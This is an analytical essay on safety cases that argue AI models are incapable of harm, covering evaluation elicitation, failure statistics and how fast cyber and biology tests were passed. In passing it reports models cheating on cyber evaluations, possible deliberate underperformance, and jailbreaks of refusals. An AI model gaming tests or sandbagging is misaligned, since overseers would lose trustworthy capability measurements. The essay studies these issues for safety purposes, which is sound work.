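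A proxy task should be easier for a model than the harmful task it stands in for, but a task that is easier for people may not be easier for a model. Claude Fable 5, which helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, failed nearly all of a visual test that people found simple. If a safety tester had used that test as an easy proxy for advanced reasoning, the model's failure would have wrongly suggested that it couldn't do advanced reasoning. Any benchmark record this uneven counts against the second premise.

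The safest proxy is a step that the attack requires. If an attack requires finding a flaw, a model working alone cannot complete the attack more often than it finds the flaw. But a person working with the model might supply the missing step, so the template also includes uplift experiments, which measure how much better people do with the model's help than without it.

Leaked questions and narrow practice are less of a problem here than they were for ordinary benchmarks. They usually raise scores, so failing despite them is slightly better evidence that a model lacks the ability. They can cause false alarms, leading a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. It is far more dangerous when a model fails the test despite having the ability, because its developer then wrongly declares it safe.

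### Getting the model's best performance

A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that the model lacks one is harder, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues considered supervised fine-tuning the best available check. The testers perform the proxy tasks themselves, train the model on records of how they did it, then test it on the tasks. If the model still fails, it probably can't do the tasks, at least not in the way the testers demonstrated.

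Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal an ability. The model might be able to do the task by a method the demonstrations don't show, the demonstrations might be too few or too similar, or the training might go wrong. An advanced model might also deliberately underperform.

How hard testers should try depends on which attackers they are worried about. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. If the attacker is skilled, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Even then, a government might have better training material than the testers, such as a private database of security flaws.

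OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best software available. Yet OpenAI treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in real use. This is realistic, but a developer needs a ceiling to argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. The developer can only set one by estimating how much better the model might do with more effort, and leaving a margin for that improvement.

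ARC-AGI-3 shows how large that margin might need to be. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% in the official harness and 45.4% on the public games in an ordinary programming tool. If the games had been a safety test, the official score would have supported a false claim that a model already available to the public lacked the tested ability.

### What a run of failures proves

Even with perfect elicitation, a model that fails every attempt may still succeed sometimes. Suppose its chance of success on each attempt is p, and attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is compatible with n failures at 95% confidence:

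p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate, 95% confidence | The same, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 4,603 | 0.065% | 0.10% |

A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. To show with 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 4,600 failures in a row. At $100 per run, that would cost about $460,000 for a single task.

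Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. A 2% chance of success per attempt becomes an 87% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A tester who made ten attempts would see only failures 82% of the time. Repetition helps some attackers more than others. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can keep trying, while someone breaking into a guarded network may set off an alarm on the first failure.

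Real attempts are also not fully independent. Suppose a model fails 200 runs, ten on each of 20 tasks. If all the runs were independent, the testers could be 95% confident that its average success rate is below 1.5%. But models often either always pass or always fail a given task, as METR found with GPT-5. In that case, the nine repeat runs on each task add no information, so the testers have only 20 independent results. At the same confidence level, the model might be able to do up to 14% of tasks of this kind.

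A model can also score zero when it is close to success, as in the 32-step tasks described earlier. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time still has a 71% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Faulty marking can also miss successes, as it did on FrontierMath.

Some proposed safety targets are far too strict to verify by counting failed trials. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Even if a model had only one chance a year to cause such an event, ruling out that probability at 95% confidence would take about 30 million failed trials. A developer would have to get most of its confidence from the other premises, above all from the claim that causing the harm is much harder than the proxy task. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical targets because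 they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably for AI.

### The case for trusting a clear failure

Failed evaluations still have value. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong enough to justify a release on their own. Their example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe however people use it. An inability argument also doesn't depend on the model refusing harmful requests. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that users had found refusals easy to get around.

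A clear failure on an easier task is especially good evidence that a model can't do a harder one. Suppose testers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. They give it an easier proxy task, which a model without the ability would always fail and a model with the ability would fail only 1% of the time. If the model fails, their estimate should drop to about 0.25%.

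The result depends heavily on the quality of the test. If weak elicitation meant that a capable model would fail the proxy half the time, the same failure would lower the chance only to 11%. These numbers are invented, but the dispute over failed evaluations is largely about whether the elicitation was good enough that a capable model would usually pass. Past mismeasured failures are a reason to doubt a low score from a single basic harness, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that persists after serious attempts at elicitation. Some models stayed near zero on ARC-AGI-3 even with harnesses they had written themselves.

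### Will the failure last?

A safety case has to cover the whole time a model is in use. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways a model that fails today could succeed later. If its developer lets it keep learning after release, it might pick up missing steps from conversations with biology professors. Someone may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, or find a better way to run it, as when people discovered that models do better if they write out their reasoning.

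A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for such advances and withdraw the model, but one that publishes it for anyone to download can't, and so needs much more confidence from the start. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompts and software, after which the developer must write a new one.

The strongest benchmark evidence against the premise that a model can't do what it fails at in testing is the same model failing and later passing. The ARC tests came close to this when better software sharply raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, though neither model had changed.

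A pass by a newer model, by contrast, doesn't contradict what the developer claimed about the old one, but it does limit how long the developer can keep making the same claim about its products. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

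### Why such arguments were expected to be temporary

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that models were unable to cause harm, because the methods for showing this were fairly well established and companies were already making such arguments informally. But they expected that models would eventually cross the capability thresholds if they kept improving, and developers would then have to argue that a model capable of causing harm would not do so.

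Clymer and colleagues reached the same conclusion by considering what models are for. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably also earn enough money online to keep itself running, which is an ability testers look for. Useful and dangerous abilities overlap even more in cybersecurity, because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, and attackers look for the same flaws. A developer that keeps making its models more useful in such a field can't keep relying on their inability to argue that they are safe.

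The other arguments were much less developed. Buhl and colleagues pointed out that nobody had well-established methods for showing that safeguards would hold or that a model was trustworthy. Developers also wouldn't need these arguments until models had become more dangerous, when mistakes would do more harm.

OpenAI had to make this change in 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it tightened security without waiting for proof. That is the right order under an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the ability is absent. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) based the case for the model's safety on refusals, monitoring and better alignment (training the model to behave as intended).

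By late September, OpenAI wanted a structured safety document before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

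## How long have failed safety evaluations stayed failed?

An inability argument holds only while models keep failing the tests it relies on. The fullest public record of how long models keep failing is in cybersecurity, where the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested leading models since 2023. For each evaluation, the table lists a leading model that failed it and the first model that passed it. The last two rows are judgements developers made about their own models.

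| Evaluation | Leading model that failed | First pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 2 months |
| Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site | Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | Mythos Preview, later version (May 2026) | 1 month |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2 months |
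| OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2 months |
| Anthropic's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which Anthropic could not rule out | 3 months |

The gaps are short partly because each starts from a late failure. GPT-4o, which also failed The Last Ones, was released in May 2024, almost two years before any model finished the evaluation. But a developer deciding on a release is usually looking at a failure by its newest model, and in these five cases a model passed within three months of such a failure.

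### Expert-level hacking challenges

The AI Security Institute tests models on capture-the-flag exercises at four levels, from tasks for technical people without security training up to tasks for experts. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete the beginner tasks in 2024, and that no model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

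Some of that rise may come from higher compute limits. The institute's chart for the harder levels starts with models from August 2025, which could use up to 50 million tokens per run. A model from 2024 might have solved a few expert tasks with the same limit. A 2026 post listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* found that raising the compute limit changes how capable models look and how fast the field seems to move.

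Another post on the list, from July 2026, reports that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber evaluations. If the scoring software counted any of the cheating as success, that would raise scores instead of lowering them. Neither problem is likely to explain a rise from zero to 73%, but because of both, April 2025 is only a rough date for when the ability appeared.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

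A capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill at a time, while a real break-in may take dozens of steps across several machines. To test whole attacks, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

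The two lower figures in the middle column below, and the "mid-teens", are what the personal blog monkfrom.earth read off the institute's chart.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 3 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mid-teens | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |

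No model produced a full solution until April 2026, but the number of steps completed had been rising for much longer, as expected when a full solution requires every step to succeed. GPT-4o's count is probably a little low, because the institute gave it 10 million tokens per run and the later models up to 100 million.

Mythos Preview's higher average came mostly from its three full solutions. Its ten runs completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in those three runs. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. There may be a hard stretch just past the middle of the range, and models that get through it may tend to finish. If so, the institute could not have predicted which model would complete the attack first, even from a careful record of step counts.

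The institute published its first results, from testing seven models on its two ranges, at most two months before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. In May it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. The earlier version had completed it in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance.

Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was stronger. The first version failed it in April, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 tries. A result for an early version of a model can therefore go out of date before the developer finishes the model.

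In April, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so it never reached the part of the test that involved attacking the equipment itself. The institute warned that the result didn't show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The April result therefore couldn't support a safety argument based on the model lacking this skill.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute believes hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and working independently. If so, developers can't keep a model's hacking scores low just by not training it to hack.

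The AI Security Institute's forecasts of these gains were too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether these results were the start of a faster trend.

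### Zero Energy

By the summer the institute needed a harder test. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak route, so a model had to find a way in that the designers didn't know about.

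The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
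| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven runs in a row, which puts its success rate under these conditions above 76% with 95% confidence. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run. The five-hour figure in the headline comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

Leaked answers are a poor explanation for these results, because the range was new and had no official solution to leak. The institute also reports that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Sol's failure is less conclusive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes the institute's warning that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

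The conditions made the test easier than a real attack in some ways:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the models did not have to get around refusals or filters.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended.

The setup error mainly affects how to interpret the pass. The models still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. Zero Energy therefore shows that they can take over a well-built network from inside, but is much weaker evidence of whether they can get in. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Assuming Sol had the same head start, the error doesn't explain why Astra succeeded and Sol didn't.

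The effects of other conditions are harder to judge. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways to attack. The models had no internet access. The institute thinks the results are "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the institute, wrote that it had expected the range to last a lot longer. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. Sol, which failed, and GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, were released only two months apart. At that pace, testers could start building a test that no current model can pass, and a model that can pass it could be released before they finish.

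### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's ratings changed almost as fast. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating that summer.

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after only a few days of internal tests. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and 25 days later it confirmed the rating. In the meantime, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the ability, but was not ready to say that the model had it.

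The confirmation rested partly on the two versions of ExploitBench. The more persuasive evidence came from experts who directed the model against real, well-protected software. OpenAI reports that Astra found flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. The flaws were previously unknown, so nobody had written down solutions to these tasks.

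The Zero Energy results later gave OpenAI's rating outside support. The institute concluded that the Astra models could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, which is enough for the Critical level.

### Does a passed cyber test mean danger?

A model that takes over a simulated network may still fail against a real one. In April, the institute pointed out that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

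Undefended ranges don't test evasion, and results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers, suggest that this gap matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, Sol, on short tasks of three kinds. Average success rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly changed in evasion, from 51% to 52%.

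Epoch AI made a different case for caution in June 2026, when it reviewed the public evidence on whether people had overhyped Mythos Preview. It combined several cyber benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch also found a real jump in exploiting software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which an attacker must also do unless the flaw is already public.

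The review also helps explain why observers disagreed about the model. Mythos Preview had two versions, and the one Anthropic released to selected organisations in April was much stronger than the earlier one. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier version could reasonably see little difference.

Epoch AI's doubt about finding flaws applies much less to Astra, which found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software during tests by both Irregular and OpenAI. The argument that claims were overstated was right about one model, but it was out of date about three months later for another company's model.

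Evidence from actual attacks is mixed. When the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, its chief warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were finding and fixing. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

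Those attacks looked nothing like Zero Energy. The UK cyber agency says that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability they would otherwise lack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost.

One reason may be that many attackers were using older AI abilities. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. In July the AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that lag still held in November, attackers' open models were roughly as capable as closed models released between April and July, before Astra. The institute cautions that its measurement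 does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

Safeguards probably also account for some of the difference. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI offers a version that refuses less only to approved security users. A few quiet months therefore reflect the safeguards and the attackers as well as the model, and are weak evidence that the model could not do more harm without the safeguards.

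### Biology: a test passed on arrival

In biology, the evidence that models had passed a threshold came earlier and is harder to interpret. The *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, April 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Many include images, and they are meant to test knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

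The Virology Capabilities Test therefore never had a period when the best models clearly fell short of experts. Like Zero Energy, it was a hard new test that a model passed in the first published results. It measures whether a model can answer questions that a virologist has already put into words. Those answers are useful to someone having trouble with lab work, but they are only part of what that person needs.

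A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft. Its policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been released in February under the weaker protections, with a warning that the next model might need more.

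One reason was a small experiment in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, participants with the model averaged 63% on the grading scale, and those with only the internet averaged 25%. Anthropic considered this ratio, about 2.5, too close to its limit to dismiss. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

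### What novices achieved in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models help with laboratory work, which is harder than planning on paper. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

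| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

People with models completed the workflow slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did better at growing cells, and that result was close to significance (p = 0.059). They also did better in three of the other four tasks, though by less, and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

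The trial is the best evidence that passing a biology test can overstate a model's danger. Models of the same generation had beaten most virologists at answering questions, yet they did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers. A person at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to help, and then carry out the advice by hand, none of which a written test measures.

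The trial is weaker evidence that the models were harmless. Only nine people completed the workflow, so the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. Its estimated range includes the factor of 2.5 from Anthropic's planning experiment, though the two experiments measured different things. The participants were novices, and a model may help a trained biologist more or less. The models are also well over a year old.

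Anthropic's decision still looks right to me. It had to decide in May 2025, nine months before these results came out, and even with them it could not have ruled out the risk, because they range from mild harm to substantial help. The trial does suggest that a developer should not treat a high score on questions as proof that novices can do the work.

The same discount doesn't apply to hacking, because a model can type the commands for a network attack itself, while a person has to carry out its biology advice. The main gaps between cyber tests and real attacks are defenders, safeguards and the starting position, and testers can simulate all three.

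### What models still fail

The record so far is mostly of tests that models have passed, which would make any failure look temporary. Models were still failing some tests when the testers last reported. The clearest examples are in FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of 226 challenges on current software and devices that contain no planted flaws. Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty.

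| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In total, Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any Elite challenges, and Astra still failed most of the Medium and Hard ones. On a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded at least once on all but one.

The predicted difficulties are not very reliable. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite group may differ in kind, but it can't contain many challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's total of 34 implies at most about 30 Elite challenges. Failing all 30 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 10% on such challenges, and if there were fewer, failing them all would be compatible with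 a higher rate.

Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that the same model broke out of a hardened browser. The two may have used different targets and defined "hardened" differently. In one of Irregular's browser tests, the protective layer around web pages was switched off, and the attack would have needed another step to work in normal use. OpenAI's experts saw the model complete such a step. Irregular's results alone would have made the failure look more conclusive than it was.

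Irregular's September results cover GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and solved Zero Energy in a little over a third of the time, but solving one test faster doesn't show that it could solve an Elite challenge.

Some of the most reassuring gaps in the record come from untested cases rather than failures. The institute has not yet tested whether a model can take over Zero Energy with a security team fighting back. It has also tested only OpenAI's models on the range, so this evidence doesn't show how the best models from Anthropic or Google would do.

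## How long should a failed safety evaluation be trusted?

A failed evaluation shows what the tested models could do on the day of the test, with the tools the testers gave them. In the record of cyber evaluations, a newer model often passed within three months of a failure. A developer who relies on a failed evaluation should therefore estimate how long the result will hold. That depends on how fast new models are improving and, for a model already released, on how much better people can learn to run it.

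### Estimating when a failure expires

The simplest estimate compares the failed task with the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. If the task would take a skilled person eight times as long as the horizon, the horizon must double three times before the best model has even odds of success. That takes about 11 months at the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, or 21 months at the older rate of 7 months.

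Even odds are too late for a safety decision, because an attacker can try more than once. METR (2026) gives a formula for the length of task t at which a model succeeds with any chosen probability p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts k between about 0.77 and 1. With p at 0.1, the formula gives a task 9 to 17 times as long as the 50% horizon. Models therefore reach a 10% success rate on a task 3.2 to 4.1 doublings before they reach 50%, which is 11 to 15 months earlier at the newer rate. In the example, a model already has a better than 10% chance at the task.

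The table applies the formula to longer tasks. The first figure in each of the last two columns uses the 3.6-month doubling time, and the figure in brackets uses 7 months.

| Task length, relative to the horizon | Chance of success today | Months until 10% success | Months until 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 11–17% | Already there | 11 (21) |
| 32 times | 3–6% | 3–7 (6–13) | 18 (35) |
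| 128 times | 0.8–2.3% | 10–14 (20–27) | 25 (49) |

These success rates are averages over many tasks of the same length. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. A model with a 10% success rate is therefore closer to one that reliably does one task in ten than to one that has a small chance at each. Repeated failure on one task is good evidence that the model can't do that task, but it may be able to do another that is just as harmful.

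The cyber ranges allow a rough check of the method. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed The Last Ones, a range that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. METR put the model's software horizon at about 12 hours, so a 50% chance of success was 0.74 doublings away, or 2.7 months at the newer rate. About three months later, in May, a version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Some of this agreement is luck. The same curve implied that Opus 4.6 had a chance of more than one in three in February, yet it never finished the range.

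### How wrong the date could be

The horizon is uncertain. Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A task eight times as long as its estimated 12-hour horizon takes 96 hours. At the newer rate, a model would have a 50% chance of completing that task after 2 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, and after 15 months if it was 5.3 hours.

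Known corrections to time-horizon estimates go in both directions. METR thinks allowing for noise in the human times could lower the Opus 4.6 estimate by 25% to 40%. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

The 10% dates are even less certain, because they depend on the part of the curve with the least data. METR's task suite for Opus 4.6 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve, which makes success on long tasks look more likely than it is. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Before that change, its 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. A curve that flat implies a 10% chance of success on tasks of 480 hours, or 12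 working weeks, a length nobody had tested.

A forecaster can also overreact to a single measurement. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours for the best public models, on newer and harder tasks, so the January forecast was nearly right.

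The rate of progress may change too. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves that match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, three doublings would take 9.8 months, compared with 10.8 at a constant rate. Seven would take 19 months instead of 25. A distant expiry date is therefore more likely to be badly wrong than a near one.

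Some of this speed-up may already have happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 3.6-month doubling time probably includes part of that speed-up, so halving it again would count that part twice.

### Dangers outside software

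METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks, and horizons differ between fields. METR (2026) reports that they are about as long in mathematics as in software but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, partly because models interpret images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. As an illustration, if horizons in visual computer use doubled every 3.6 months, they would take 19 to 24 months to reach today's software horizons, but visual skills may improve at a different rate.

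The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models, so a tester can't use it to set an expiry date where human time predicts little about difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found only a weak link between the two in video understanding and across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

AI progress may also be slower on tasks where software can't check the answers. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress, but cautions that it may not extend to these tasks. In laboratory biology, results are slow to confirm, and the novices in the 2025 trial still had to do the work by hand, so a failed evaluation there might stay valid for longer than the software trend suggests. But if a novice lacks only one piece of advice, the next model may supply it even when average progress is slow.

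The best substitute is a trend from the same field. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would take 14 months to reach tasks eight times as long as their current horizon. The next two leading models exceeded even that trend. Very long tasks are another problem for any such trend, because most human projects that last months involve working with other people, which METR's tasks don't.

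### Improving a model after release

A released model that failed a test can later pass it if users give it better software or tools, fine-tune it, or let it compute for longer on each attempt. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured the gains from such methods as the increase in training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount.

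| Method | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search and other tools | More than 20 times, on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9 times, on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Having a checking model pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 times, on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
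| Running it as an agent that plans, remembers and retries | More than 10 times, on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |

Most of the methods in the study improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. On that estimate, 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest methods, at 0.01%, would cost $5,000. Far more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a frontier model. The study relied on other researchers' results, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have also since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so these old gains should not be added to a current model's score.

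Large gains are still possible, as OpenAI's two settings showed on ARC-AGI-3 and Poetiq's software showed on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq's result gives a rough safety margin. Going from 31% to 54% multiplies the odds of success by 2.6. On a task eight times as long as the horizon, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from 11–17% to 25–34%. That equals about five or six months of progress by newer models on METR's curve, but users could get it as soon as they found the method. A gain on puzzles may not carry over to a dangerous task, so a tester would do better to measure the effect on tasks in the same field.

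How long a failed evaluation can be trusted probably also depends on which kind of skill the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of models fresh from general training with the best scores that models reached after further training. The untuned models scored close to the best on a test that depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. This suggests that fine-tuning is less likely to help a model pass if it fails for lack of knowledge than if it fails for lack of reasoning, although search tools can supply missing facts. However, Zhang and colleagues compared many different models and did not retest one model over time.

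### Making a failure more dependable

Testers can get more warning from a failed test if they record how far the model got. A model that gets 90% of steps right still fails nearly every attempt at a 32-step attack. A developer can therefore decide in advance to add safeguards when a model reaches that level, instead of waiting for a full success. The record is less useful if one step is much harder than the others, as may have been true in The Last Ones.

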